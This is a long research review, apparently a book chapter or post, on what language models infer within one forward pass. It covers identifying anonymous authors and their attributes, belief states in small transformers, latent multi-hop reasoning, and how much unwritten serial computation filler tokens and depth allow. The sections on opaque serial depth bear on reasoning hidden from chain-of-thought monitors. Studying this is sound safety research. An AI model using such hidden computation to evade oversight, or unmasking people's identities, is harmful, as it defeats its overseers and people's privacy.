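The comment's topic also helped by ruling out almost everyone, since few people write publicly and in detail about language models. The prompt never mentioned LessWrong, yet the GPT-4 base model gave substantial probability only to people who comment there. The test can't show how much the comment's style added.

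What the model saw in training is harder to assess. It could link gwern's style to his name only because it had trained on his other writing, which is a legitimate basis for an estimate. But if it had also trained on this comment with his name attached, it could have recalled the answer. Testing it on a comment written after its training data ends would rule that out. Two comments are also far too few to estimate an accuracy rate, particularly when one of the authors is so prolific.

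Base models can also reveal an estimate of the author without naming anyone. Another user gave the GPT-4 base model a personal essay, and one continuation was a second post listing the writer's supposed opinions. Several were unusual opinions that the user held but didn't think the essay had hinted at. The list also included opinions the user didn't hold, and the continuations missed the user's main interest, AI. With several continuations and many opinions, some surprising matches are likely by chance.

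### Estimating gender, age and location

Most people have published far less than gwern. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a follow-up to janus's result, looked at what a model could tell about ordinary people. *Language Models Model Us* used GPT-3.5-turbo, a post-trained model, and dating profiles from 2012, with 300 profiles in most of the experiments. The model read about 300 words by each person and answered questions such as "male or female?" with one word, so it had no chance to write out any reasoning. The baseline used only how common each answer was in the population:

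| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Age, up to 30 or older | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

When guessing sexuality, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the base rate too little weight. One answer was right for 93 percent of the people, so a good estimator would need strong clues to choose another, but the model often did so on weak clues. The study didn't test a base model, which might do better because post-training tends to damage calibration.

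Removing profiles with words that indicated the author's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90 to 88 percent, so explicit giveaways explained little of the result. To check whether the result depended on texts seen in training, the study also used student essays too recent to be in the training data. Accuracy on gender fell to 80 percent, but the essays were on set topics, which may account for the whole drop.

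*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The models had to infer up to eight attributes per person, including location, occupation and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2 percent of the time. Llama 2 models scored 51 percent with 7 billion weights and 66 percent with 70 billion. Staab and colleagues call the models "pretrained", but GPT-4 and most of the others were post-trained assistants, and the prompt asked them to give their reasoning.

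In one example, somebody complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. That one rare phrase was enough for GPT-4 to place them in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre to turn right from the left-hand lane.

The 85.5 percent figure doesn't show that GPT-4 could profile a random Reddit user this well. Staab and colleagues chose forums where personal details were likely to appear, and they produced the correct answers themselves by reading the comments. The test therefore covers only attributes that a person could infer with some confidence. About a quarter of the original labels were in the easiest of five categories. For some of the harder labels, the labellers used search engines or the names of the forums, which the models didn't see.

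The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed places, dates, organisations and other identifying details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent in the easiest category, but only from 69 to 62 percent in the hardest. So much of the success came from direct statements, and a good part of the rest came from less obvious clues such as regional phrases.

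Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They gave pretrained models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. They searched for the set of answers that the model could best predict from one another, without supplying any correct answers. The only added rule was that a man couldn't have written both posts in a pair. This method reached 80 percent accuracy, the same as using the true answers as examples or training data. Five human annotators reached about 60 percent, and a commercial post-trained model also scored below 80 percent when prompted.

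Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task where the right answer depended on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, so it seems to bring out distinctions a model already makes rather than create new ones. That supports the view that pretraining taught these models to distinguish men's blog posts from women's. It doesn't show that the models relied on style, because the posts in a pair could be about different topics.

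### Larger tests of author identification

In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) found a way to reduce the influence of topic. They had a post-trained model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then gave another model the neutral version of the disputed text, along with the neutral and original versions of one text by a candidate author. If this example made the disputed text's original wording more probable, they counted that as evidence for the candidate. They call the models that supplied these probabilities "foundational", which suggests they were base models.

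On three collections of English fiction, this method picked the right candidate 33, 46 and 70 percent of the time with a Gemma model of 1 billion weights, and 71, 70 and 89 percent of the time with a Llama model of 8 billion. On company emails, accuracy stayed between 21 and 24 percent regardless of model size. The model didn't need to have seen the authors before, because the prompt included examples of their writing. It also saw the neutral version first, which supplied the content and left mainly style to predict. But Miralles-González and colleagues note that style and content may not be fully separable, since features of style that should be neutral often vary with topic.

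Recent post-trained models can name authors from memory, without examples or a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. From a single review, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person out of 3,342 reviewers 55 percent of the time. It also gave the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69 percent of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

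These texts can't have been in the training data, but other writing by the same people often was, and this made them much easier to identify. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate how familiar it was with each author from the name alone. It correctly attributed 92 percent of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and none of the 91 by authors it rated as unknown. Topic probably mattered as well. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 79 percent of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13 percent in one about anthropology, though the forums may also differ in how much of their text was in the training data.

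The models' confidence estimates for these answers were cautious. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. It named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in only 0.3 percent of its answers.

The information about these authors must come largely from pretraining, so the base versions of these models probably contain much of it. But we can't assume the base models would score as well, because the post-trained models wrote out their observations before answering. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased accuracy from 8 to 38 percent.

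Informal tests have given mixed results. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7, also a post-trained model, named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school report and a college application essay. It failed to name friends of hers who had published little, though for one of them it guessed two other members of the same private chat group. A reader discussing *Claude doesn't know who you are* writes that about half of the people who tried such tests confirmed the ability and half found the opposite. This disagreement isn't very surprising, because they used different texts, prompts and versions of Claude, and had published different amounts of writing.

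*Truesight* (2026), named after a slang term for the ability to infer things about a text's author, argues that most of the evidence is anecdotal and proposes a systematic benchmark, with separate tests for inferring personal attributes and for choosing an author from a list. Researchers would repeat the tests after masking names and places, shuffling sentences and paraphrasing the text. They would also recruit people whose writing had never been in any training data and compare them with public authors. The proposal recommends scoring the probabilities of fixed answers, partly because post-trained models may decline to speculate about people. This method would also suit base models. Nobody had built the benchmark when the proposal appeared. Desai and colleagues have since dealt thoroughly with the problem of prior exposure to an author's writing, but they tested no base models.

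### Belief states in small transformers

Nobody can calculate the best possible estimate for a real author, so it is hard to say how close a model comes to it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) by training small networks on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, with fixed probabilities.

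Their simplest illustration repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts reading partway through doesn't know which of these comes next but can estimate it from the tokens. After token *x*, the observer's new probability for state *j* is

b′(j) = [Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i)] / P(x),

where *b(i)* is the old probability of state *i*, and *P(x, j | i)* is the chance that the process emits *x* and moves from *i* to *j*. Dividing by *P(x)*, the total probability of the token, makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the sequence 1, 0, 0, this gives:

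| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a belief state, a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The chance that the next token is 0 is the same before any tokens as it is after "1, 0", but the belief states differ. After "1, 0", another 0 shows which hidden state the process is in, while a 0 at the start doesn't. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs to predict later tokens.

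In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They calculated the ideal belief state for every input and fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to that belief state. The ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the map reproduced it. The match improved during training and held for inputs not used in the fitting. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

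A second process emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between belief states in the activations matched the ideal distances closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

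These networks were trained only to predict the next token, so they are small base models. The experiment shows that such training can produce good estimates of a hidden state that no token names. It doesn't show how the network calculates these estimates or whether it uses them, and Shai and colleagues say they didn't test for Bayesian updating directly. Human writing is also far more complicated than a process with three to five states.

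Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. A Gemma 2 base model generated 400,000 short documents while software pushed its activations in one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights on the documents alone. A linear probe on this network's activations identified the current direction 58 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and an ideal observer with full access to the first model's probabilities would be right 76 percent of the time.

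The evidence for such belief states in large models trained on ordinary text is still thin. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the pretrained model Gemma 2 9B and found 13 groups of internal features that might encode belief states about things like formality or grammatical person. In five groups, the combined features predicted the next token better than any single feature. Changing the activations gave further supporting evidence for only one of the five, which seemed to concern grammatical person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and none of the groups concerned who the author was.

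### Estimates without deliberation

In the statistical sense, the GPT-4 base model did infer that gwern was the likely author, because its probabilities moved strongly towards the right name when the text changed. The test gives no evidence that the model listed possible authors and ruled them out. Adding up learned associations between names and the text's words and opinions would produce the same probabilities. A base model could infer in the same way that a text is a test, although people who say a model has done this often have a longer chain of reasoning in mind.

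Post-trained models' explanations also suggest a mapping. Piper writes that the reasons Claude gave for naming her as the author were often nonsense, such as that a film she had reviewed was a famous favourite among effective altruists. Desai and colleagues found something similar when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because a date in it predated language models. But replacing every year in 190 texts with 2026 changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

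Written reasoning also added almost nothing when a model was already familiar with the author. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, accuracy was 88 percent at low effort and 89 percent at maximum effort. Reasoning helped a lot with less familiar users, but a base model that has to give a name as its next token can't write any reasoning first.

Some evidence suggests that a model can hold a separate internal estimate of a person. *Language Models Model Us* describes a 2024 study, supervised by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, in which probes read age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. The probes were at least 94 percent accurate on artificial conversations. With 19 real users, average accuracy rose from about 55 to 80 percent as the conversation went on, and users could correct the estimates by changing the activations. An equivalent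 test on a base model would change the model's estimate of a note's author from a doctor to a relative, then check whether the medical terms, abbreviations and signature all change to match.

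## Can a base model combine two facts without writing the steps down?

A base model may guess something about the writer directly from a few telling words. Other predictions seem to need an intermediate step. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person first recalls that Stevie Wonder sang the song, and then that his mother was called Lula. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) use this example to ask whether a language model does something similar.

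Each lookup is called a hop. The hops are connected by the bridge fact, which is missing from the prompt. Here, it is that the singer is Stevie Wonder. If a model writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder" before answering, the bridge fact becomes part of its input and only one lookup remains. In latent reasoning, the model has to find the bridge fact and use it within one forward pass.

As with *Dracula* and Dublin, a model may get the right answer from a direct link instead, since a biography of Stevie Wonder will probably mention both "Superstition" and Lula. Researchers have therefore looked for the bridge inside networks and written questions for which no direct link should exist.

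### Two lookups in one pass

On the usual account, early layers find the bridge and later layers use it to look up the second fact. Much of the evidence comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied six pretrained Llama and Pythia models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

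To find the bridge, the researchers took the activations at the word "Imagine" from one layer and inserted them into an unrelated text. This text described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn, and the activations replaced the next name. If the model then described John Lennon, the activations must have encoded him.

In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge (such as Lennon) first appeared around layer 9 on average, at the end of the description ("the performer of Imagine"). The answer first appeared around layer 13 or 14, at the last word of the prompt. Between those layers, information has to pass from the first position to the second, and Biran and colleagues found signs of this in at least 78 percent of the correctly answered prompts for every model. One sign was that the answer changed when they stopped the last word from drawing on the earlier position for a few layers. However,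 they could read the bridge in only 46 percent of Llama 3 8B's correct answers. In the rest, either their method missed it or the model reached the answer another way.

This account explains how a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose the weights linking Lennon to Ono are in layers 10 to 14. If the network identifies Lennon by layer 9, those layers can still retrieve Ono. If it identifies him only at layer 16, those layers have already run and can't run again in the same forward pass. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" avoids this problem because it includes his name.

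Biran and colleagues checked this on prompts where a model answered both single questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared around layer 12 in these failures, three layers later than in the successes. But in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so a late bridge can't be the only cause.

### Changing the bridge inside the network

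Researchers use activation patching to test whether the network relies on the bridge. They save activations from one prompt, insert them while the model processes another, and see how the prediction changes. Marks and Tegmark used this method for their swaps between Toronto and Chicago.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies the method to an unwritten bridge in Gemma 2 27B, apparently the base version. One prompt was "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," where each place is followed by its country's capital, so "Rome" should come next. Another was "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," where the numbers are international calling codes. The experimenters saved the output of two attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between positions) from the model's run on the Oshawa prompt and inserted it into the run on the Florence prompt.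 The model then gave substantial probability to "Ottawa".

Oshawa is in Canada, but Ottawa, the Canadian capital, wasn't the correct answer to either prompt. The best explanation is that the inserted activations represented Canada, and that later layers used the country to produce the kind of answer the prompt required. A memorised link between Florence and Rome couldn't produce "Ottawa". In one set of such swaps, from prompts about universities and calling codes to prompts about cities and capitals, the matching capital became the model's top answer more than 40 percent of the time. Without the swap, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 had only a weak and noisy version of the same mechanism.

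Biran and colleagues used patching to test whether the network finds bridges too late. They saved activations from a later layer and put them back into an earlier layer at the same position of the same prompt, so the network could run them through layers they had already passed. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the failures. That range is an upper limit, because they counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some successes may have been luck. Still, patching adds no facts to the network, so many of the failures probably came from the order of the lookups.

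### How often do both hops happen?

Yang and colleagues tried to measure each hop separately in LLaMA-2 base models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds. For the first hop, they calculated the probability the network would give to "Stevie" right after the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" if it stopped at a given layer. This probability should be higher than after "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", neither of which refers to Stevie Wonder.

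For the second hop, they altered the activations to strengthen the bridge:

h′ = h + α∇R(h).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *R* is the logarithm of the probability of "Stevie", ∇*R* is the direction in which *R* rises fastest, and α is the size of the change. If the network uses the bridge, a tiny change in this direction should make its predictions more like those it gives after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". These are the shares of prompts that moved in the expected direction, at the best layer for each model:

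| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, different relation to the song | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it. The smallest model passed both tests on up to 46 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. These percentages count any movement in the right direction as a success, however small, and don't measure whether the model's answer was correct. They also come from whichever layer did best, which inflates them slightly.

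The averages combine very different results for different kinds of prompt. The 70-billion-weight model showed both hops in more than 64 percent of cases for 12 of the 52 kinds. One of those kinds was about the national anthem of the country led by a named president. Other kinds gave almost no evidence of two hops.

### Removing the shortcuts

These experiments left open how often a model gets the right answer by combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, takes up that question. One prompt asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without the bridge. Johansson is American, so many documents link her name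 to the answer, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

The researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 questions. For each model, they also dropped the questions it could answer with the subject missing, as in "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". They then scored each of the 41 models only on questions for which it gave both single facts correctly. A model that gives both facts correctly for 1,000 questions and the right combined answer to 76 of them scores 7.6 percent.

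That was GPT-4o's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 percent, and both are post-trained models. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8 percent, so it had the facts and could combine them on paper. The results without written steps depended enormously on the kind of bridge:

| Bridge | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The anthem of the country where a university is | 84.5% | 82.6% |
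| Year | The Nobel laureate in literature in the year a person was born | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect performance on years, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. The high scores come from the questions with a country as the bridge, and there are only 166 of those. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about a country together or already combined. An article about France may cover its cities, its anthem and its government. Few writers have a reason to connect a chemist's year of birth with that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.

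Without the filtering, scores on a similar set of questions were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also checked an older test, Compositional Celebrities, and found that for 85 percent of its questions the subject and answer appeared together in a single public collection. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model combined two facts.

The follow-up includes one direct test of a base model. The developers of OLMo 7B had released 557 copies of it saved during pretraining, along with all the training text in order, so Yang and colleagues could be certain that a subject and an answer had never appeared together. They found 110 questions for which the model got both single facts right at some point and was probably not guessing. At least one copy answered 13 of these correctly, and in 12 of the 13 the model had learned the single facts before it got the combination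 right. This is good evidence that pretraining alone can produce some latent two-hop reasoning. But the test was lenient, since a correct answer from any one of the 557 copies was enough, and the model still failed on 97 of the questions.

### Combining facts that a model has just learned

No search of training data can catch every document that might supply an answer, particularly for models whose data is secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four post-trained models on 30 wordings of each fact, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training also included 450 other invented families, with the two-hop answers supplied as examples of the task.

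The models learned the individual facts and could generally combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and neither gave the right city a higher probability than a random city from the test.

The results changed with where the facts came from:

| Fact linking the subject to the bridge | Fact linking the bridge to the answer | Two-hop answers without written steps |
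|---|---|---|
| Newly taught | Newly taught, in a separate document | Chance |
| Newly taught | Newly taught, in the same document | Some success |
| Given in the prompt | Given in the prompt | Some success |
| Newly taught | Learned in pretraining | About 20% correct |

When both facts come from the same document, a model could answer correctly without combining them. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, training can link the two directly.

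The result in the bottom row is much harder to explain away. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. The surname might hint at Finland in a question about countries, but it gives no hint of Scala. The model knew about 65 percent of the real facts it needed, and it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it knew both. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning.

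They also tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong layers. If facts were spread evenly and layer order were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order by chance. They trained the facts about spouses into layers 0 to 12 and the facts about birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, which should have put every pair in the right order, but the models still failed. Training the network to represent Hay internally whenever a question mentioned Russ's spouse didn't help either.

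None of these were base models, but post-training probably didn't cause their failures. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same problem in models whose pretraining they controlled. The models answered 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but couldn't answer questions that combined two facts, such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" The researchers then tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the pretraining text. This helped with new questions about people who had appeared in such combinations, but never with questions about people who hadn't. So the models didn't learn a general way to combine any two facts they knew.

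### Two hops with every fact in the prompt

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed recall from the problem. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, as in "Ann was born in 1987", then gave those of three more people indirectly, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". It ended with "Bob was born in the year of". The names and years were random, so the model could not recall the answer from training. Picking one of the three years at random gives a score of 33.3 percent.

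This is the cleanest test of two-hop reasoning on base models. Allen-Zhu trained 64 networks from scratch, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, on 1 trillion or 2 trillion tokens of web text, and tested them before any post-training. Some were transformers and others were "linear" models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. All but the 8-billion-weight transformers scored within five points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50 percent, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest:

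0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

Even this lead mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. But in the one-hop version, where the prompt listed five people's birth years and the network had to give one of them, every network scored at least 99.1 percent without the Wikipedia text, and the transformers scored at least 99.5 percent with 500 tokens of it. Other wordings, and facts about cities or colleges instead of birth years, gave much the same results.

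The failure is striking because the question is only seven short sentences long. But the task differs from the one about Stevie Wonder's mother, where the model has to retrieve both facts from its weights. Here it has to find them in the text through attention. A network could be good at one task and bad at the other. The country questions suggest that some models have well-trained pathways between stored facts, which wouldn't help with Ann and Bob.

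Allen-Zhu's result also seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when all the facts were in the prompt. That model is about the same size, but Meta trained it on roughly 15 times as much text and then post-trained it, and either difference could matter. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends including simple two-hop examples in pretraining data early on. The 50 percent score therefore describes base models of a certain size and amount of training rather than a limit on base models in general.

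### Do the layers take turns?

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (January 2026) still describes latent multi-hop reasoning as a staged process that a network with too few layers cannot complete. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that the sequence in which the bridge comes before the answer does not hold in longer questions.

They used the same method as Biran and colleagues to read activations in GPT-J, a base model, and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four hops. With two hops, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. With four hops in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge at the subject's name only from layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model had to finish each hop before starting the next.

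Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects from them. In GPT-J, disturbing the early activations near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing those at the subject's name. In the stronger Llama model, disturbing the activations at the subject's name had the larger effect.

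Their results may partly reflect guessing. If a question ends by asking for the official language of some country, "English" is a likely guess even before the network has identified the country. Liu and colleagues studied questions for which the models got the final answer and all the single facts right, but the models could still have used shortcuts. An early answer could therefore be a lucky guess that later layers confirm. A network may also use several routes at once. Balesni and colleagues mention a study that found real two-hop mechanisms alongside shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model.

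Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 percent of them. It learned the remaining 5 percent only as single facts. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions that used one of these remaining facts for the first hop, but it stayed near chance when the second hop used one.

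The reason seems to be that the network learns to find a single fact by the middle layers, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5 for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. So training on a single fact never teaches the upper layers to look it up, which a second hop requires.

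The network also represented a bridge it had worked out differently from the same item in the input. At layer 5, the two representations had a similarity of about zero, on a scale where 1 is identical. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a mismatch like this. A network that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output, which may not be the form it needs to look up where Hay was born. This could explain why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help.

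Zhang and colleagues then built a network that applies the same four layers twice, so that what it learns for the first hop is available for the second. The similarity rose to 0.81. The network correctly answered 97 percent of questions when it had learned the second fact only in isolation, and 84 percent when it had learned both facts only in isolation. In a version with real facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

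Most language models don't reuse their layers in this way, so they need another way to make a fact available for a second hop. Pretraining may provide one for well-known subjects. Many documents refer to Scala indirectly, perhaps as the language a program is written in, and then include more facts about it. Predicting such text would train the upper layers to look up facts about Scala from a description. By contrast, Hay appeared in Balesni and colleagues' training data only as Russ's spouse and, in separate documents, as someone born in Showing. This difference would explain why the models could combine a new fact with an old one but not two new ones, though nobody yet knows whether this explanation is right for large models.

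## How many unwritten steps can the strongest models take?

The largest base models in Allen-Zhu's experiment, with 8 billion weights, had only begun to combine two facts from a prompt. Much larger models can do more, and researchers have tested some on chains of three or more facts. All these tests used post-trained models, because the developers of the strongest models don't release the base versions. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

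### Why layers limit a chain of steps

A forward pass does an enormous number of calculations, but most happen in parallel. Suppose that looking up a stored fact takes eight layers. A 32-layer network could then use the same eight layers to look up when each of twenty composers died, because none of those facts depends on another. But if each lookup needs the result of the previous one, the network has room for only four.

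Counting layers is a crude way to compare networks, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use circuit depth, a measure from computer science. They break a network's calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition, and count the operations in the longest sequence where each one needs the result of the previous one. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one.

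Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of serial steps between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so this depth is that of a single forward pass. If the model writes a step down, the new token enters at the bottom layer and the count starts again.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an approximate formula for a standard network with *L* layers, *d* numbers in each token's list and *n* tokens of text:

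depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17).

With 32 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and 4,096 tokens of text, this comes to 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count slightly differently, put the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at no more than 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits because there might be a shallower way to arrange the same calculation.

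A depth of 2,464 allows fewer than 2,464 hops, because one lookup takes many additions and multiplications, and nobody knows the smallest number a lookup needs. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve efficiently have no shallow circuit, including planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. But those results describe how depth must grow as problems get bigger, so we can't use them to work out how many hops a particular network can take.

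The number of hops a model can take in one pass matters even when it writes out its reasoning. Allen-Zhu points out that taking two hops per written step instead of one could double the depth of the model's reasoning without lengthening what it writes.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models answer better if the prompt adds meaningless text after the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. These filler tokens contain no reasoning, and in the example above they would hardly change the serial depth. But each one gives the network another list of numbers to work on, in parallel with the rest. This can help because only the positions after the end of the question can take the whole question into account, and without filler there are very few of these before the answer.

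Repeating the question probably helps for a similar reason. The network first processes the opening words without the rest of the question, but when those words appear again in the second copy, the complete question is already in its input.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both had been through post-training, but not the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. These were the scores with and without filler:

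| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of small equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the network needs space after it has read the question.

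Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions by converting the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as the network normally does only after its last layer. In questions like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number tended to appear at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

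They also swapped the activations at the filler positions between pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and in 13 percent of cases it became the model's answer. So the model was using information it had stored at the filler positions.

On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. This looks like an ordinary forward pass with more room for computation, rather than a written derivation with the words removed. Filler doesn't help every model, however. A 480-billion-weight Qwen 3 model improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition, and a 2023 study of commercial models found no benefit.

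### Two, three and four hops

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, published a test of unwritten reasoning about real facts. A two-hop question might be "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" A three-hop question might be "What is the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died?"

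Greenblatt took several precautions to keep models from answering correctly without reasoning. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. The facts in a question had little to do with each other, so few documents would mention the first and last together. Greenblatt also left out descriptions that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears with "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model hardly needs a separate step to identify him.

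The prompts gave sample questions with answers. Some also added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

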